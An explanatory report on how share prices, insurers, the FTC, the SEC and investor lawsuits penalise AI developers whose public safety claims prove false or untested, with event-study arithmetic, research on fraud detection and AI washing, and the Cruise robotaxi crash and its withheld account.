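# How markets, insurers and regulators respond when AI developers' safety claims prove unsupported

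## Safety claims and the three ways a developer can be penalised for them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often make public safety claims, describing their systems as safe, accurate, tested, monitored or contained. These claims can appear in an advertisement, a technical report, a share prospectus or an interview with the chief executive, and they matter commercially because few customers, investors or insurers can test the systems themselves. Some claims turn out to be false or exaggerated, or to rest on no test. Investors can then sell their shares or sue, insurers can charge more or withdraw cover, and regulators can fine the developer, order changes or take away a permit. No single authority decides the overall penalty, and the three groups work from different evidence and at very different speeds. In the United States, most of the law they rely on is decades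 older than the products.

### Four ways a safety claim fails

Failed claims can look alike in a headline and still differ a good deal in law:

- The claim was false when the developer made it. Investors allege this of Cruise, formerly General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, over its account of a 2023 crash, and a judge found it plausible that Cruise had misdirected them on purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025).
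- The developer had no adequate test behind the claim. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, recounts the US government's allegation that Workado sold a detector of AI-written text as accurate for average users, although its model had trained mainly on academic writing.
- The developer promised something and later dropped it. Imagine a company that pledges outside testing before every release, then ships a model without it because a rival has moved first.
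- The claim was true and a stronger model overtook it. Imagine a company that correctly reports that its model cannot break into a corporate network, and leaves the statement on its website after releasing a model that can.

These cases differ in timing, which matters because courts mostly judge a statement as of the day the speaker made it. A broken promise is therefore hard to punish as fraud, since the speaker may have meant it. In a suit by Tesla investors, the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, held that the investors had not shown that Elon Musk disbelieved his own timeline for full self-driving. It added that letters involving California's motor vehicle regulator, from late 2020 and March 2021, could not prove that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. By the same reasoning, a claim later overtaken by a new model was not fraud when the developer first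 made it. Repeating the claim about the new model is a problem, because the old test is not evidence about the product now on sale.

### How investors, insurers and regulators act

Shareholders can move first because they don't need proof to sell. They bought at a price based on the claim being true. When a corrective disclosure (news that an earlier statement was wrong) comes out, anyone who believes it can sell within minutes. If a developer's shares are not publicly traded, there is no daily price to fall, so its backers must wait until the next funding round to demand a lower price or stay away. Suing is slower and requires far more knowledge. US investors must set out specific facts pointing to fraud before they can make the company hand over its internal documents, so they depend on journalists, former employees and regulators for those facts.

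An insurer usually sees a developer's safety claim in an application form, where the developer describes its controls. The insurer then sets a premium and a limit, which is the most it will pay. Most business policies run for a year. If the insurer comes to distrust the description, at renewal it can raise the premium, lower the limit, or add an exclusion, which removes a kind of loss from the policy. It can do any of these simply because it believes it cannot price the risk. To rescind a policy, which means cancelling it from its start, the insurer has to show that the buyer misstated a material fact, one that would have changed the insurer's decision or its price. If it cannot show this, the contract mostly binds it until the year ends.

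The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest legal authority over AI products sold in the United States. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the procedure the FTC (2025) describes, staff send the company a civil investigative demand (an order to produce documents, testimony or written answers), generally without announcing it. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint or go to court. The company may settle by accepting an order without admitting liability, and the public gets 30 days to comment before the order becomes final. Alternatively, it may contest the complaint before an administrative law judge, then before the commissioners, and then in a federal appeals court.

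A first breach of section 5 does not by itself expose a company to civil penalties. The FTC can seek them when a company violates an existing order or a trade rule, or when it knew that the commissioners had already ruled against the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in early 2026, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). To recover consumers' losses after an administrative order, the agency must also persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Settlements can still include payments. DiResta describes a proposed order requiring a media company to pay $880,000 over an "Active Listening" advertising service that, the FTC alleged, did not listen to anything.

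When a business needs a permit to operate, suspending the permit penalises it faster than an FTC order does. A suspension stops revenue immediately, whereas an FTC order mostly governs what the company may say next. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits over misrepresentations about the safety of its technology, according to a shareholder complaint summarised in *General Motors Company*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Robbins LLP.

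### What the FTC has to show

The FTC still applies the test for deception that it set out in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC need not show that the claim actually misled anyone or that the seller intended to deceive. Safety claims count as material almost automatically. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one, and fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

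Advertisers must also have evidence for an objective claim before they make it. This separate requirement, called substantiation, is probably the more dangerous one for AI developers. Under the FTC's (1984) policy, an advertiser who lacks a "reasonable basis" when making a claim has broken the law even if the claim later proves true. Later evidence can persuade the agency to drop a case or write a narrower order, but it does not erase the breach. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. How much evidence is enough also depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefit to consumers if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

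Safety claims must meet a higher standard. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* calls for competent and reliable scientific evidence behind any claim about a product's safety features. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. If the FTC sends a company this notice, which summarises past rulings, it can later prove that the company knew the practice was unlawful, which allows it to seek civil penalties. The standard is less clear for a language model than for a car brake, because experts do not agree on which tests show that a model is safe.

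The FTC has also narrowed its AI work since 2025. A White House plan directed it to review past investigations and orders that burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could have used to produce fake reviews. DiResta calls the result a dual approach, in which the agency brings fewer cases about how people might misuse AI tools but continues to bring cases about false statements. Safety claims fall into the second group. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC said that a wrong answer from an AI system is not in itself a deception, but that a company may deceive if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are.

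### What investors have to prove

Investors who say a company lied to them usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. A Justice Department brief (2019) lists six elements: a material misstatement or omission, scienter (roughly, intent to deceive or recklessness), a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance on the statement, economic loss, and loss causation (a link between the misstatement and the loss). Disputes over safety claims tend to be about the misstatement, scienter and loss causation.

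Scienter means that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Investors have to plead facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.*, that inference must be cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. AI developers can offer the innocent explanation that the technology is hard and unpredictable. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that this worked for Tesla. The company had warned investors that its driving technology was highly complex and constantly changing, and the Ninth Circuit held that the warnings undercut any inference of fraud from missed deadlines. Honestly believing an untested claim does not protect a developer under the FTC's test.

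Loss causation means that the misstatement itself caused the investors' loss. The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price is not yet a loss. The buyer might resell at the same inflated price, and a later fall could have other causes. The New York Times quoted Justice Breyer as listing changed economic circumstances, changed investor expectations and new facts about the industry or the firm among the possible causes. So investors need a corrective disclosure and a price fall that they can tie to it.

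People who buy shares in a new public offering can sue more easily. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets them sue over a false statement of material fact in the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public (summarised in LexisNexis' *U.S. Supreme Court Securities Litigation Decisions*). They do not have to prove scienter against the company. A developer that goes public therefore faces a stricter standard for any safety claims in that document.

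### Facts and puffery

Neither investors nor the FTC can do much about puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to treat as a statement of fact. "Our most trustworthy model yet" is probably puffery, but "Our model refuses 99% of requests for weapon designs" is a factual claim, because someone could run the requests and count the refusals.

Mealey's, in *Judge* (2023), reported that a judge let investors sue the lending platform Upstart for saying its AI model approved more loans at lower rates than traditional systems, which was a verifiable claim, but not for calling its AI "magical". Context can change how such praise is treated. The FTC once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in a television antenna advertisement because the exaggerated claims around it gave the phrase more weight with buyers.

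Opinions get similar protection. A federal court in California dismissed an investor suit against the software company GitLab in August 2025, partly because its executives had kept saying "we believe" and "we think". The investors also had thin evidence. Three former employees described gaps in performance, but none could name a feature that fell short. Pao and colleagues treat qualifiers like "we believe" as an effective defence, but the FTC can still act against an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold, or one that misrepresents the basis for it.

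Pao and colleagues also conclude from the Cruise litigation that technical language is riskier than plain English, because the judge dismissed the challenge to "fully driverless" but let a challenge to "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering grade, go forward. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) gives a different reason for the dismissal, which fits the reported ruling better. Cruise had told investors that "driverless" meant no safety driver in the car and had disclosed that remote operators could step in, so the investors had not shown the phrase to be false. On that reading, plain words are no safer than jargon, and a company protects itself by explaining what its words cover.

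Polek (2026), in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, doubts that investors ignore upbeat talk about AI as readily as judges assume. Polek cites a 2025 event study by Anup Basnet and colleagues, in which companies' shares rose abnormally after their first substantive AI disclosures in annual reports. The study covered AI disclosures in general, but if a claim can raise a share price, correcting it could lower the price.

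### Measuring the loss with an event study

An event study is the standard way to estimate how much of a price fall belongs to one piece of news. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion admits that it never ran a safety test it had advertised, and its shares fall 6% on a day when the whole market falls 2%. The first step is to work out what the shares would have done anyway. That depends on beta, the number of percentage points a share typically moves when the market moves by one, which economists estimate from past prices. With a beta of 1.5:

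- expected return: 1.5 × (−2%) = −3%
- abnormal return, the part that the market does not explain: −6% − (−3%) = −3%
- loss in value: 3% of $100 billion = $3 billion

Reputational loss is the fall in a company's value beyond the fines, damages and repair costs it can expect to pay. If investors expect the company to pay $0.5 billion in fines and damages, and no repair costs, then $2.5 billion of the $3 billion fall in its value is reputational loss.

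The $2.5 billion is a remainder, so it includes everything the other figures miss. Some of it may be lost future sales to customers who no longer trust the developer. Some may be value that the false claim had added to the share price, and losing that is more a correction than a punishment. The remainder also includes any error in investors' estimates of the fines. A single day's return is also noisy. If the company's abnormal return ordinarily has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a fall of 3% or more would occur by chance on about one day in fifteen, which is one reason measured reputational losses come from studies of many firms. A second announcement on the same day, or a leak the week before, can make the estimate unusable.

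### When a false claim pays

A developer that thinks only about money will compare what a false claim brings in with what it is likely to cost. The claim pays unless

G < p × (F + D + L) / (1 + r)^t

where G is the gain from the claim, p the chance of detection, F the fine, D the damages, L the profit on lost business, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years before the developer pays.

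Suppose a false safety claim earns a developer $200 million in extra profit. If the claim were exposed, the developer would face a $20 million fine, $180 million in damages and $500 million in lost business, a total of $700 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $175 million. If the penalty is paid after four years and the discount rate is 10%, that is worth about $120 million today, so the developer would still expect to gain about $80 million from the false claim.

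Doubling the fine adds only about $3 million to the expected cost, and even the original $20 million fine would require about 377 violations at $53,088 each. The chance of detection matters far more. At a 40% chance of detection, an immediate penalty would have an expected cost of $280 million, and the lie would lose money. If the same penalty came four years later, its expected cost would be about $191 million in present value, and the lie would be profitable again.

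Using a single p is a simplification, because the parts of the penalty have different probabilities. A newspaper story may be enough to lose customers, while damages also require a plaintiff who can plead scienter. For a claim that nobody tested, G includes the money and time saved by skipping the test. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when investors sue executives over how they ran the company. If it covered $150 million of the damages here, the developer's expected cost would drop from about $120 million to $94 million. An insurer that excludes such losses puts that cost back on the developer, whether or not it intends to discipline anyone.

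## What share prices and investor lawsuits show across many firms

The most reliable figures on what a discovered falsehood costs a company come from fields older than AI: accounting fraud, pollution and the mis-selling of financial products. Economists have run event studies on hundreds of these cases and compared the fall in each firm's value with the fines and damages it paid. Average losses range from 38% of the firm's value to nothing measurable, depending partly on whether the victims did business with the firm.

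### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Between 1978 and 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, and the Justice Department began 585 enforcement actions over misstated accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all of them, adding up the share-price reactions to each piece of news about a case. The firms lost 38% of their market value on average. For a company worth $10 billion, the loss would break down roughly like this:

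- $0.9 billion is a correction, because investors now see the true accounts
- $0.3 billion is the fines and settlements they expect the company to pay
- $2.5 billion is lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and dearer finance and supplies

The study separated the correction of the inflated share price from reputational loss. For each dollar by which the share price had been inflated, the average firm lost that dollar and a further $3.08, of which $2.71 was reputational loss and $0.36 was legal penalties. Regulators and courts imposed a fine or settlement on the firm in 231 of the 585 cases.

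Karpoff and colleagues also found larger reputational losses at firms that rely more on implicit contracts, which are promises that customers and suppliers take on trust because nobody can write them down fully or enforce them. An AI developer's promise that its model is safe seems similar. But the 38% figure is not a forecast for AI developers, because the sample contains only firms that the government pursued, about 0.3% of listed companies in an average year. The cases also involve false accounts, which mislead investors about what they are buying, while a false claim about a chatbot's safety may leave the accounts correct.

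Pollution cases show a very different result. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms which broke environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, leaving little loss to attribute to reputation. The following figures come from a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova. The sample had 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and the first press report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69% on average. Where the penalties were known, the mean fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the mean cost of compliance and clean-up was $93.6 million. The reputational loss was about a fifth of the fall in value and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

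Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this result with the original data and then repeated the analysis on more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational part of the fall was again insignificant.

A likely reason is that the victims of pollution usually aren't the polluter's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. People who live downstream of a paper mill mostly don't buy its paper, and its customers get the same paper as before. When a firm cheats its customers, each of them has a reason to leave or demand better terms.

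Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested this explanation within a single system of regulation, the UK's. They used the fact that UK regulators at the time normally said nothing until they had finished a case, and then published the finding and the fine together. News of a US case comes out over several years, through rumours, an announced investigation, charges, a fine and then investor suits. Investor suits were practically unknown in the UK, so investors did not have to guess what else the firm would pay.

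The authors began with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then dropped 28 in which the news had got out early, seven that gave no compensation figure, and eight whose effect was hard to separate from that of a change of ownership or other company news. For the remaining 40, they measured abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after.

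| Who suffered | Cases | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% |
| Outsiders | 14 | +0.24% (not significant) |
| All | 40 | −1.68% |

The cases involving customers and investors included ten of mis-selling and two of misleading advertising, the closest parallels in the finance literature to a false safety claim. Share prices of the firms in the customer and investor cases did not recover over the next ten days. The cases involving outsiders included weak controls on money laundering and failures to report trades. Across the sample, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines and were unrelated to the size of the fine. Armour and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the fall in share prices merely reflected profits the firms would lose by giving up the forbidden practice.

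Forty cases is a small sample, and 29 of them involved financial companies, which depend on trust. Large firms also lost proportionately less than small ones, so a developer worth $500 billion would probably lose less than the roughly $13 billion implied by a 2.62% fall. Armour and colleagues also note that a larger study of US corporate lawsuits, which included many milder disputes, found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had.

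Still, 2% or 3% looks like a better starting point than 38% for a developer that a regulator catches exaggerating the safety of one product. The higher figure might apply where the whole business depends on the safety claim, as it does for a robotaxi company.

The distinction between customers and outsiders implies that AI developers' share prices will fall after some safety failures but barely move after others that do as much harm. A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool because of a false accuracy figure is a customer and can cancel. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using a voice-cloning model is an outsider and may never learn which company built it. If the pattern from pollution and money laundering holds for AI, investors will care about harm to outsiders only as far as they expect fines, damages or a lost permit. Regulators would then have to impose nearly all of the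 penalty. However, business customers may also leave a developer if harm to outsiders has made its name an embarrassment, even if its product still works for them.

### How much misconduct stays hidden

These losses fall only on firms that get caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate how many escape detection. After the scandal at Andersen's client Enron in late 2001, about a fifth of large US listed companies had to find a new auditor, and journalists, short sellers and the new auditors looked hard at their books. The study compared frauds at these companies with frauds at other firms, counting only those that had started before the scandal.

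Suppose the extra scrutiny exposes fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 1% of similar firms. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, ordinary scrutiny finds at most one fraud in three, because the extra scrutiny will have missed some too. The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more likely to commit fraud than similar firms. Earlier accounting research had found no difference in quality between Andersen's audits and those of other auditors, although Andersen's reputation makes the assumption sound doubtful.

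Dyck and colleagues estimate that 33% of frauds are detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) and that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The frauds in their data are alleged frauds that ended in settlements. Directors' and officers' insurance does not cover executives whom a court convicts, so defendants have a strong reason to settle before a verdict.

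Whether a false claim is profitable depends heavily on the detection rate, and also on how soon the penalty comes. The hypothetical developer from the previous section gains $200 million from a false safety claim and faces $700 million in total penalties if exposed. With a 33% chance of detection, an immediate penalty has an expected cost of $231 million, so the claim loses money. If the penalty comes four years later, the expected cost falls to about $158 million at a 10% discount rate, and the claim is profitable.

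However, 33% may be the wrong rate for safety claims, because it draws mainly on accounting misconduct. The estimate for all securities fraud, including false statements unrelated to the accounts, was 47%. At that rate, even the delayed penalty would cost about $225 million, and the developer would lose money by lying. Both percentages are upper bounds, and the Andersen experiment provides weaker evidence for the broader category because new auditors mostly look for accounting problems.

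Some safety claims are also much easier to check than others. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. But outsiders usually have to rely on an employee, a victim or the developer itself to learn whether the developer ran a particular test before release, or whether an AI agent stayed inside its test environment.

A firm that regulators catch loses an extra $3.08 for every dollar of inflation in its share price. Combining that figure with the other study's one-in-three chance of detection gives a rough expected loss of about $1.02 per dollar. The firm collects the full dollar only if it sells shares at the inflated price, and most firms sell few shares in any given year, so shareholders as a group should normally expect to lose money from lying. But Dyck and colleagues point out that managers who own only a small part of a company may break the law even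 when doing so costs the company more than it gains.

### What investors pay for talk about AI

Research on AI claims has focused on AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a company uses or what its AI can do. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) compared what 721 US companies said about AI with what they did between 2016 and 2024. "AI talk" is the share of managers' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls about the company's current in-house investment in AI. Li used a language model to filter out remarks about outside suppliers and future plans. "AI walk" is the share of the company's jobs that involve AI, taken from employees' online résumés.

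Companies that talked more about AI hired more AI staff than other companies, mainly because they were bigger and richer. When Li compared each company only with its own past, more talk about AI did not predict more AI hiring at any point in the next two years, though it had before 2019.

Talking about AI nevertheless raised share prices in the short run. When a company's AI talk was one standard deviation higher, its abnormal return over the three days around an earnings announcement was about 0.25 percentage points higher. (Li gives the figure in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, but the other numbers in the same table only make sense as percentages.) For a company worth $10 billion, that is $25 million. AI hiring had no such effect, and investors did not reliably discount the shares of companies that talked about AI but later hired no AI staff.

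They did so later. Over 360 days, each additional standard deviation of talk about AI was associated with returns about 1.2% lower at companies that hired no AI staff in the following year, and about 1.4% higher at the others. The evidence for this later penalty is weaker than for the early gain, because the penalty is statistically significant only when Li controls for the companies' finances.

Funds that specialise in AI seem to have been more sceptical. A company that talked more about AI attracted slightly more of them, but this effect disappeared if it had no hiring to back up the talk. The discount for unsupported talk was weaker among institutional investors in general, and it was not statistically significant for the share of the company that funds owned. Funds could not have known about hiring that had not happened yet, so they were presumably relying on other signs, such as whether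 the company gave any details.

Li also found that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, companies whose chief executives had the most wealth tied to the share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives had the least. The two groups hardly differed in AI hiring. This fits the point about executives' private incentives, although these chief executives may also have run companies that had more to say about AI.

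Investors appear to have judged AI claims better in an earlier period. For *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, which Polek cites, Basnet, Elias and colleagues hand-sorted the AI passages in US companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018. About 60% described concrete plans, and these raised a company's value, while vague or speculative mentions had no effect. The result may differ from Li's because AI was not yet fashionable, or because annual reports carry more legal risk than remarks on a call.

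Neither study is about safety, and Li excluded information and technology companies, so the developers of the leading models are not in that sample. Still, if investors pay more for specific statements than for vague ones, as Basnet and colleagues found, the safety claims that raise a developer's value are likely to be the factual ones, for which investors and the FTC can hold it to account. Puffery carries less legal risk but probably adds less to the developer's value.

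### Whether share prices include AI risk

Investors might also demand a higher return for holding companies that are exposed to AI risk in general. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for this in 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI and risk from 2016 to 2025. The method has four steps:

1. A topic model groups the articles by the words they share. It found 18 topics, and Shen kept the 14 that really concerned AI risk.
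2. A second model compares each topic's vocabulary with the risk definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into seven domains.
3. The amount of news in each domain on each day becomes a "factor", a daily series that can move share prices.
4. Shen measures how strongly each company's shares move with surprises in that factor, and checks whether the most sensitive shares earn higher returns afterwards.

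Four domains produced a factor: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only misinformation carried a reliable premium. After adjusting for other known risks, shares that tended to rise with unexpected news about misinformation beat those that tended to fall with it by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, a large gap of roughly 6% to 7% a year.

The label is misleading, though, because the whole factor comes from part of a single topic, and its peaks coincide with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen thinks investors want compensation for holding shares that do badly when AI policy is uncertain, which would mean they are pricing regulation.

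The result doesn't show whether investors respond to AI safety, because there was no safety factor to test. The catalogue has a domain for "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", but the matching step gave it zero weight in all 14 topics. The articles Shen read included one about Microsoft restricting its Bing chatbot after it gave unhinged responses. But such stories were scattered across broader topics about government, platforms or technology, and the matching step worked on whole topics, not individual articles.

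Investors can protect themselves against one company's failure by holding many companies, so standard theory says they should get no extra return for bearing that risk. Shen expected little from the safety domain for this reason. The cost of a false claim to a single developer would appear as a sudden fall in its own shares. Measuring that fall requires an event study, because even a working safety factor would not show it.

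### Investor lawsuits about AI

Investors who lose money in such a fall can sue together in a securities class action. Two consultancies, Cornerstone Research and NERA, count these suits every six months. They define the suits slightly differently, but their counts show the same trend. NERA counted about 233 federal suits in 2023, a recent peak, and 205 in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* recorded a drop from 226 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Filings picked up again in the first half of 2026, when NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counted 118 federal suits and Cornerstone counted 121 federal and state suits.

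AI accounts for part of the rise. NERA found 18 AI-related suits in those six months, against 17 in all of 2025, as Alston & Bird (2026) report. Cornerstone's figures show how uneven the flow has been:

| Period | All suits | AI-related suits | Disclosure losses, all suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 114 | 12 | about $395 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | 93 | 4 | about $299 billion |
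| First half of 2026 | 121 | 15 | $529 billion |

Some of the 2025 entries come from subtracting one published total from another. InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) projects 30 AI suits for the full year by doubling the first-half count. The same method would have projected 24 for 2025, but that year ended with 16.

AI cases made up 13% of Cornerstone's main category of filings in early 2026 but nearly three-quarters of the investor losses alleged. If that share refers to the disclosure losses in the table, losses averaged about $26 billion in each of the 15 AI cases and about $1.3 billion in each of the hundred or so others. A few very large cases probably account for most of the AI losses. Joseph Grundfest, the Stanford law professor who runs the database behind Cornerstone's report, attributed the imbalance to "a small number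 of high-impact matters", according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026).

A disclosure loss is the whole drop in a company's market value around the day when, according to the suit, the truth came out. It includes any general fall in the market that day and the effect of any other news about the company, so those sums are neither damages nor abnormal returns. Cornerstone's alternative measure, which starts from the highest price during the period covered by the suit, came to $1.86 trillion for the first half of 2026. Both figures mostly reflect how highly investors had valued the companies beforehand.

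A fair guess is that three or fewer of Cornerstone's 15 AI cases concern safety, though this could easily be off by two or three. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that seven of the 15 related to AI development and five to data centres. The data-centre cases are very unlikely to be about whether an AI system was safe, which leaves at most ten that could be. The real number is probably much lower, because the half-year's suits were spread across sectors including software services, semiconductors and energy, according to CFO Dive, and chipmakers and power companies make few claims about the safety of AI systems. The remaining cases are probably about what the technology can do, how much demand there is for it, or how much the company is spending.

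The imbalance makes sense given how the suits begin. Dyck and colleagues describe a nearly automatic process in which specialist lawyers respond to a large fall in a share price by filing a suit and combing the company's reports for misstatements. Disappointing sales or a delayed data centre will move the share price of a fast-growing company far more reliably than a failed safety test. Cornerstone's Alexander Aganin similarly told CFO Dive that when a company that investors expect to grow quickly has a setback, its shares may drop a lot and a class action may follow.

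Judges dismiss many of these suits partly because the lawyers start from a fall in the share price and must then find a false statement behind it and evidence of scienter. Often they find only puffery or a forecast that proved too optimistic. Dyck and colleagues base their main measure of fraud on a dataset that excludes all dismissed cases and all settlements below $3 million, to weed out frivolous suits.

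Investors could also sue an AI developer for concealing a breach of a safety law, even if it had never advertised its model as safe, provided the breach mattered enough to its business. In about 35% of the securities fraud cases in that dataset, the fraud consisted of hiding some other violation of the law. In one example from Dyck and colleagues, the Justice Department indicted the auction house Sotheby's for price fixing, and shareholders then sued because it had not told them how much of its revenue depended on the scheme.

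### The SEC's cases over AI washing

The SEC can bring a case even if no share price has fallen, and its AI-washing cases have mostly involved small companies. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it fed their data into AI models that helped choose its investments, but the SEC found Delphia had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, a claim it could not support. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

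In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but remote workers had to step in on most orders. Presto also had not disclosed that early versions of the system ran on another company's technology. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law and imposed no fine.

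The most serious case involved Nate, a shopping app. In April 2025 the SEC sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors in New York brought criminal charges. They allege that Saniger raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases automatically, while contract workers overseas were doing it by hand.

The three settlements totaled $400,000, less than 2% of the $23.5 million in legal penalties that the average firm in the accounting-fraud study paid. All four cases concerned whether the AI existed or did the work, not whether it endangered anyone. Investigators can check such claims far more easily than claims about safety.

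The cases may have cost other companies more than they cost the defendants. Zhang and Damani (2026), in *The Cost of AI Washing*, studied the prices of cryptocurrency tokens marketed as AI projects around three SEC actions in 2024 and 2025. The actions concerned AI claims in traditional finance, not the tokens, but after the early actions the AI tokens fell significantly more than matched tokens without the label. The effect had weakened by the third action, which Zhang and Damani interpret as a sign that investors learned quickly. Investors could also have learned less from the third action because they had already marked the tokens down. Crypto traders are not typical investors, so the result is weak evidence about how a large developer's shares would respond. It does suggest that exposing one company's exaggerated claims can cast doubt on similar claims by others, and a developer deciding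 whether to exaggerate has no reason to consider those companies' losses.

The SEC has reportedly become less active in 2026, though Alston & Bird describe a general decrease in enforcement and do not single out AI washing. They warn companies not to be reassured by this, since a private suit needs only a large fall in the share price and a plausible theory of fraud. Mandatory arbitration, which some companies may write into their corporate rules, would be a bigger change for investors. Shareholders would then have to bring their claims one at a time before a private arbitrator, and few have lost enough to make that worthwhile.

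## Cruise: a withheld crash account and the loss of its permit

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its right to run driverless cars in California 22 days after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Its fines for misleading or incomplete accounts of the crash totaled about $2.1 million, and the first came more than eight months after the crash. GM owned about four-fifths of Cruise at the time of the crash. By the end of 2024, it had spent more than $10 billion on the company and decided to stop funding robotaxis.

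### What Cruise and GM had claimed

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On 10 August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, allowed it to charge fares at any time of day (CPUC, 2023). GM said in its annual report for 2022 that safety would set the pace of Cruise's expansion.

Executives made bolder claims to investors, many of which appear in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a March 2025 court ruling published on FindLaw. In October 2021 Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, said Cruise had solved the problem of building a system that drives at least as well as a human. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, allegedly said several times that the cars were already safer than a human driver. Ammann's successor, Kyle Vogt, said in March 2022 that almost no technical work was left before Cruise could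 earn revenue. Cruise's valuation had reached about $30 billion in February 2021, more than half of GM's market value, and GM projected that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade.

The investors who sued cite former employees who describe a much less capable product than Cruise had claimed. These employees allege that the cars often stalled in traffic, had trouble recognising children and needed people to retrieve them almost every night. Vogt acknowledged after the crash that remote staff had assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time.

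Judge Shalina Kumar nevertheless dismissed the investors' claim over the phrase "safer than a human driver", because they had no figures on how often human drivers make the same mistakes. Investors will often have this problem, since they have to show that a comparative safety claim is false. The FTC's substantiation requirement puts that burden on the developer instead.

### The crash and the missing 20 feet

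A human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Cruise's software misread the impact as a side collision, so it made the car pull over. The car drove about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, with the woman underneath.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response to the crash, and Cruise filed the firm's report with the utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. Senior leaders then decided to leave Cruise's public statement unchanged, partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that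 the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, although senior members of the team knew by then that this was false. Staff also showed reporters a video that ended before the car dragged her.

With officials, the plan was to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, and then wait for questions. The results varied:

- **The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)**, the federal car-safety agency, saw a video that cut out before the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, but left the dragging out of the written crash report it filed an hour later and out of an update the following week.
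- **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)** says that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present say they played all of it, with connection problems. A search of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. The DMV received a copy on 13 October.
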